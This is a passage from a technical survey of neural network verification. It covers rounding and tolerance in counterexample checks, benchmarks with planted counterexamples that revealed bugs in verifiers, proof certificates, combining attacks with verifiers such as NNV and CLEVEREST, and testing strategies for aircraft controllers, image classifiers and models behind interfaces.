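The second column gives the number credited under the exact check. The tolerance changed 433 "true" answers from correct to incorrect, 382 of them from SobolBox, but didn't change the number of counterexamples credited to any tool.

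Neither count is clearly right. The exact check can reject a real counterexample because of rounding on the checking machine. The tolerance can accept a false one, as Ladner and colleagues explain, because relaxing a property's limits changes the property. If an output must stay below 0.6 and its true maximum is 0.5999999, a proof of the property is correct, but a tolerance of one millionth would allow that maximum to count as a counterexample. Both counts also miss any false proof for which no tool found a counterexample.

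Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the region, and the organizers run the network on it with fixed software versions. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample counts against any tool that reported a proof. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample avoids a penalty, but the counterexample does not count against any other tool. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the organizers' run also rounds its numbers, so the result in a borderline case can still depend on the software and machine.

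Rounding affects proofs as well as counterexamples. Many verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds after every step. A proof that the correct class leads by at least 0.1 will normally still hold for the deployed network, but a proof of a lead of 0.0000001 may not. The verifier's own arithmetic can also round a bound in the unsafe direction. PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* instead analyzes the network's floating-point program directly.

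### Testing verifiers with planted counterexamples

Ordinary bugs can undermine proofs more seriously than rounding errors. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every query in the vision-transformer benchmark, and no participant found a counterexample to any of them. Zhou and colleagues report that the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

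The organizers usually detect a false proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. SAT ReLU avoids this dependence because its designer knows the answers in advance, but its networks are translated logic formulas. Zhou and colleagues wanted known answers for networks closer to ordinary classifiers. They build their test cases as follows:

1. They choose an input, pick a random point within ε of it, and assign that point a random wrong class. The point must be at least a set fraction of ε away, so that it is clearly separate from the original.
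2. They train the network to misclassify the point, but only by a small margin. A larger margin would make the point easier for an attack to find.
3. At the same time, they attack the surrounding region and train the network to resist. Training on each new adversarial example tends to undo what the network learned from earlier ones, so they keep the examples from several recent rounds.
4. They run a stronger attack and discard every case in which it finds a counterexample, or in which the network classifies the planted point correctly after all.

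The collection also includes inputs without a planted counterexample, so developers can't assume that every property is false. It has 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples. A verifier that reports a proof for any of those 206 cases has a bug. Zhou and colleagues found bugs this way in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

These bugs don't contradict the published proofs that the methods are sound, because those proofs concern the algorithm, and a programmer can still implement a sound algorithm incorrectly. A verifier that passes all 206 cases in the benchmark may also contain a bug that none of them triggers.

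In the 2026 competition, Agate, a new tool, had 955 incorrect or unsupported results. Its developer traced many invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out. NeuralSAT had 94 such results, nnenum had 58, and α,β-CROWN and CORA had one each. These counts don't show how often each tool's proofs are false, because they also include missing or invalid counterexamples. Those errors are less dangerous because anyone can detect them by running the network.

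### Proofs that another program can check

A user can check a counterexample without trusting the tool that found it. Proof certificates would let a user do the same for a proof. The verifier outputs a justification for its result, and a separate, much simpler program checks it.

The small network h(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) never exceeds 0.6 for x between −1 and 1. A certificate for this claim could record the two cases from the branch-and-bound proof, which give upper bounds of 0 for x ≤ 0 and 0.5 for x ≥ 0.

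The checker confirms that the two cases cover the whole range, that each bound follows from the network's equations, and that both bounds are below 0.6. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the split or how many others it tried. For a case that contains no inputs, the certificate lists the multipliers that produce a contradiction. If one case requires both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5, adding the two conditions gives 0.5 ≤ 0, and the checker only has to repeat the addition. It can calculate with exact fractions, so that a rounding error in the verifier doesn't lead it to accept a false proof.

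A certificate can be very large because it needs an entry for every case in the final proof, and a hard query can produce millions of cases. The user still has to trust the checker and confirm that the certificate refers to the right network and property. If the checker treats the network's arithmetic as exact, the certificate does not cover rounding in the deployed network.

Zhou and colleagues note that existing proof-producing verifiers can certify their own results but can't check those of other tools. The competition does not yet require certificates. Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a longer-term goal and cite growing research on generating proofs, including work by NeuralSAT's developers.

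## Choosing between the methods and combining them

Attacks, verifiers and rankings give different kinds of results, so a tester can use a fast method to reduce the work left for a slow one, as verifiers already do with attacks. The suitable combination depends mainly on whether the tester has the weights, the labels and a precise property to check.

### Searching for a counterexample before a proof

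One counterexample ends a query, and an attack can often find one in seconds. Most verification tools therefore look for a counterexample before they attempt a proof. If an attack takes one second and a proof attempt takes 100, attacking first adds 100 seconds to a set of 100 queries and saves up to 100 seconds on each query it refutes. It saves time overall if it refutes more than one query in a hundred. In the 2026 competition, 37% of the queries that α,β-CROWN settled had counterexamples.

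NNV's developers, whose description Ladner and colleagues reproduce, follow the search with increasingly precise calculations:

1. NNV simulates the network on a fixed number of inputs from the region. If one of them violates the property, the query is over.
2. Otherwise it calculates a coarse set that contains every possible output. If the whole set satisfies the property, the property holds.
3. If the coarse set is too large to prove the property, NNV calculates a tighter one.
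4. Where the network allows it, NNV finally calculates the exact set of outputs. It stops when it has proved the property or run out of time.

The small network h(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), with x from −1 to 1, shows why this order saves work. Every x above 0.4, or 30% of the range, is a counterexample to the claim that h(x) is at most 0.4. Ten random simulations would miss all of these inputs only about 3% of the time. For the true claim that h(x) is at most 0.6, simulation finds no counterexample and the coarser bounds are too loose, so only the exact analysis proves it.

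The quality of the search matters more on images. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark in 2026, NNV found 12 counterexamples, while SuperSimple, whose attack follows the gradient, found 33, as many as α,β-CROWN. But on the five-input ACAS Xu networks, SuperSimple found only 38 counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 47.

An attack can also settle several queries at once. For most of their test images, Deng and colleagues searched for the smallest number of changed pixels that fooled the network. If three pixels were enough for an image, they could skip its queries for four, five and six pixels as well. After this step, FocusBranch had 3,189 queries left and proved 2,799 of them.

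### Attacking a simplified network

NNV runs its search once, before the proof, whereas *CLEVEREST* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses attacks repeatedly during the proof. It builds on CEGAR-NN, an earlier verifier that merges neurons to make a smaller network. The merging is designed so that a proof about the smaller network also holds for the original.

Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1:

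y = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) + ReLU(2x₁ + x₂)

Merging the original network's two neurons, with the larger of each pair of weights, gives 2 × ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂). This output is never below the original output y, and its maximum is 8, which proves the claim "y never exceeds 9". The claim "y never exceeds 5" fails for the merged network at (1, 1), and it also fails for the original network, which outputs 6 there. The claim "y never exceeds 7" fails for the merged network at the same point, but this is a false alarm because the original output is only 6, so the tool has to separate the neurons again.

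CEGAR-NN calls a full verifier every time it checks a simplified network. CLEVEREST replaces most of those calls with attacks:

1. It attacks the simplified network.
2. If the attack finds a counterexample, CLEVEREST runs the original network on it. A failure there refutes the property.
3. If the original network passes, CLEVEREST restores some merged neurons and attacks again.
4. If the attack finds nothing, CLEVEREST calls the verifier. A proof ends the query, and a counterexample goes through the same check on the original network.

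Zhao and colleagues tested 90 properties of the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of three hours each. CLEVEREST solved 62 and CEGAR-NN solved 41. On the properties that both solved, CLEVEREST took an average of 2,076 seconds, 42% less than CEGAR-NN's 3,584.

Part of the difference in solved queries arises because the older tool gave wrong results for simplified networks in 28 queries. A fairer baseline is CEGAR-NN with the new tool's method of choosing which neurons to merge, a method that also relies on attacks. This version made no such errors and solved 55 queries. The new tool solved seven more because it attacks during the loop. Those attacks reduced the average number of verifier calls per query from 2.49 to 1.00, which was the minimum because all 90 properties were true.

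The gain was much larger on 900 robustness queries, nearly all of them false. CLEVEREST was 29.5 times as fast on average, because the attack refuted most of the properties without calling the verifier. But these networks have only about 300 neurons, and the experiments don't show that the gain would be as large on large image classifiers.

### Running a solver on an imitation

A tester who doesn't have the model's weights can run a solver on a small imitation of the model and check the solver's findings on the real model. Learning-based testing originally worked this way, and Rahman and Eisty developed their ranking method from it. *An Efficient Model Inference Algorithm for Learning-based Testing of Reactive Systems* (2020) describes learning-based testing as a heuristic that learns a system by using tests as queries. The survey *Beyond Pass/Fail* (2025) lists applications to web and Android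 software as well as machine learning.

*Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (2020) uses a decision tree as the imitation, and *MLCheck* (2021) also allows a neural network. Suppose a bank requires that a higher income never lower an applicant's credit score. The test would go as follows:

1. The tester runs the bank's model on some applicants and trains a decision tree on its answers.
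2. The solver Z3 searches the tree for two applicants who differ only in income, where the richer one has the lower score.
3. The tester runs the bank's model on both applicants. If the richer one scores lower there too, the model has broken the rule.
4. If not, the tree was wrong. The tester adds the model's answers to the training data and trains the tree again.

A wrong imitation can produce false candidates, each of which takes a few runs of the model to check. It can also hide real failures. If the bank's model lowers scores between incomes of 40,000 and 42,000 but the tree has no such dip, Z3 will prove that the tree follows the rule, and the tester won't find the dip. CLEVEREST can transfer a proof from its simplified network because it builds that network from the original weights. An imitation trained on the model's answers has no guaranteed relation to the model on other inputs,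 so the tester can transfer only counterexamples, after checking them on the model.

More accurate imitations are often harder for a solver to analyse. *Uncertainty-Driven Black-Box Test Data Generation* (2016) points out that this excludes whole families of learning algorithms, including some that might imitate the system better. Rahman and Eisty replaced the solver with mutants of the imitation for this reason. That allows a more complicated imitation, but their method ordered failures no better than chance. The solver-based version seems best suited to models with few inputs and a clear rule, such as the credit example. A decision tree is unlikely to imitate a photograph classifier well enough.

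### One machine-day for 7,000 images

Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 test images correctly, and an attack finds adversarial examples for 3,000 of them. The other 7,000 need a verifier. If every query takes 100 seconds, one machine can check 864 images in a day, or 12% of those remaining, so the user has to choose which ones to check.

If the user chooses the 864 images at random, they can report an estimate for all 7,000. Suppose the verifier proves robustness for 691 of the 864, refutes it for 9 and leaves 164 undecided. It could then probably prove robustness for about 80% of the 7,000, with a 95% margin of error of 2.5 percentage points. This is about 56% of the full test set. If all the undecided images were robust, about 69% of the test set would be robust, so the user should report both figures.

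Choosing by failure score means the day's verification covers the images most likely to be vulnerable. Suppose the attack missed adversarial examples for 70 of the 7,000 images. A perfect ranking would place all 70 among the 864 chosen, while a random choice would include about nine. After choosing by score, the user could report every counterexample and proof, but could not use their proportions to estimate robustness among the other 6,136 images.

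A strong attack, however, may leave few failures to find by ranking, as the CIFAR-100 results suggest. Images are also harder to prove robust when the correct class has only a small lead, because the bounds must be tighter. Ranking images by a failure score could therefore use up the verification time on queries that time out.

Choosing images by how serious an error would be lets the user report on every image in a smaller group. Suppose 1,100 of the 10,000 images show stop signs, the attack succeeded on 300 of those, and there is time to run the verifier on the other 800. If it proves 700 robust and can't decide the remaining 100, the user can report how many stop-sign images in the test set are robust, not robust or undecided, with no sampling error. The result doesn't apply to other signs or to new photographs of stop signs.

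For a safety report, it is best to choose test inputs by the consequence of an error, if the user can name the dangerous errors in advance. A user who also needs an overall error rate can reserve 200 queries for a random sample, which gives a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. Choosing inputs by failure score better suits a developer who wants examples for repairing the network.

### A small aircraft controller

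A complete verifier is the best choice for a network like ACAS Xu, because the manufacturer has the weights and engineers can state requirements as ranges of aircraft positions and speeds. The best tools settle every competition query on these networks within hours, so engineers can run them all without ranking them first. In 2026, seven tools also settled all 62 queries in the Collins Aerospace benchmark on aircraft parts.

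Aviation regulators have not yet settled what evidence they will accept for such networks. *ER-022* (2021), from the European aviation standards body EUROCAE, analysed why engineers could not rely on existing standards for AI. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has since begun to write rules and published its first proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA's plan also includes "acceptable means of compliance", which describe ways for a manufacturer to meet the rules.

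In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) lists the evidence it considers relevant, including requirements, verification, robustness testing, data quality and monitoring in service, all linked to the aircraft's safety assessment. The agency wants to know how a developer verified robustness, but the paper does not require a formal proof. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools and methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives. EASA (2026) opened its latest draft guidance, which covers more kinds of AI and more advanced automation, for comment until 12 August.

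Manufacturers expect to need more than ordinary tests. Collins Aerospace writes in its benchmark description, reproduced by Kaulen and colleagues, that safety-critical functions need "high-assurance design and verification methods" to be approved. The company considers checking correctness and robustness a crucial step in showing that a network has no unintended functions. Collins and EASA published a joint report on formal methods for this purpose in 2023.

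A manufacturer should therefore present proofs as one part of the evidence, alongside tests of the whole aircraft system and records of the training data. It should also consider how far the regulator can trust the verifier. EASA proposes that an AI-based tool may not need formal qualification if someone independently verifies all its output. A verifier isn't necessarily AI-based, but by the same reasoning, proofs that a separate program can check are preferable.

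### An image classifier with known weights

For an image classifier, the tester should attack every labelled image first, then verify either a sample or the images where an error would do the most harm. Verifying every image may take too long, as the run times for whole test sets showed. If the developer can retrain the network, certified training can make more of the proofs succeed, but the network loses some accuracy.

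If the network is small and the attack is short, the tester can leave out the ranking and run the attack on every image. The attack tests each image directly, while a ranking only predicts which images will fail.

Strong attacks can take a lot of computation. When preparing the competition's ViT benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team removed vulnerable images using an attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, or up to 100,000 steps per image. For 10,000 images that all withstand the attack, this would take a billion steps, or about 28 hours at 10,000 steps per second.

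A tester can use a ranking to choose which images get the long attack. The tester first runs a ten-step attack on all 10,000 images, which takes ten seconds at the same speed. The tester then ranks the images that withstood it, starting with those where the correct class has the smallest remaining lead, and runs the long attack on the first 1,000. This takes at most 2.8 hours. It may miss an image on which the correct class keeps a large lead almost everywhere but loses it in a small region. The tester therefore can't report the remaining images as having withstood the long attack.

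### A model behind an interface

A tester without access to the weights cannot run a verifier. To estimate how often the model fails on ordinary inputs, the tester should label a random sample and compare the model's predictions with the labels. To find out whether small changes to an input can cause errors, the tester should use an attack that works without gradients.

Attacks that don't use a network's weights can work well on models with few inputs. SobolBox, which works this way, found 42 counterexamples on the ACAS Xu benchmark in 2026, four more than SuperSimple found with gradients. One of SobolBox's searches, Sign-OPT, follows the boundary between classes and needs only the predicted class. ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, but an image has thousands, so a similar search may take far more runs of the model, and the model's owner may charge for each run or block the tester.

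Randomized smoothing can be run through an interface, but its guarantee covers the smoothed model, not the original. At 10,000 noisy copies per image, certifying 100 images takes a million runs, which is rarely practical on a paid interface. If a customer needs a guarantee about the original model, the contract should require the owner to run a verifier and supply evidence that an independent party can check.

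A ranking helps if the interface returns probabilities and the tester has many unlabelled inputs. If the interface returns only classes, the tester would do better to use the runs for random samples and attacks than for building an imitation model like Rahman and Eisty's, given their results.

### A stream of unlabelled production data

Ranking is most useful after deployment, when a model receives far more inputs than people can label. A verifier can't replace the labels, because a proof of local robustness doesn't show that the predicted class is correct.

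Suppose a service receives 50,000 images a day and its staff can label 500. They could rank the images by output probability, with the least confident predictions first, and label the top 400 plus 100 drawn at random from the day's images. The top 400 should contain many of the model's uncertain errors, which the developers can study and use for retraining. The random images can also reveal confident errors, including successful attacks, which the ranking tends to put last.

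Only the random images give a simple estimate of the error rate. If the model misclassifies 3 of the 100, the estimate is 3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. After 30 days the staff have 3,000 labeled random images. If the model misclassified 90 of them, the estimate for the month is also 3%, with a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points.

A rise in the random sample's error rate is a warning that the inputs have changed or someone is attacking the model. A rise among the top-ranked images is harder to interpret, because a larger pool that day or a change in the model's confidence can also cause it. If errors made with high confidence appear in the random sample, the staff should label more images at random or switch to a ranking such as DuFP that compares inputs with the training data.
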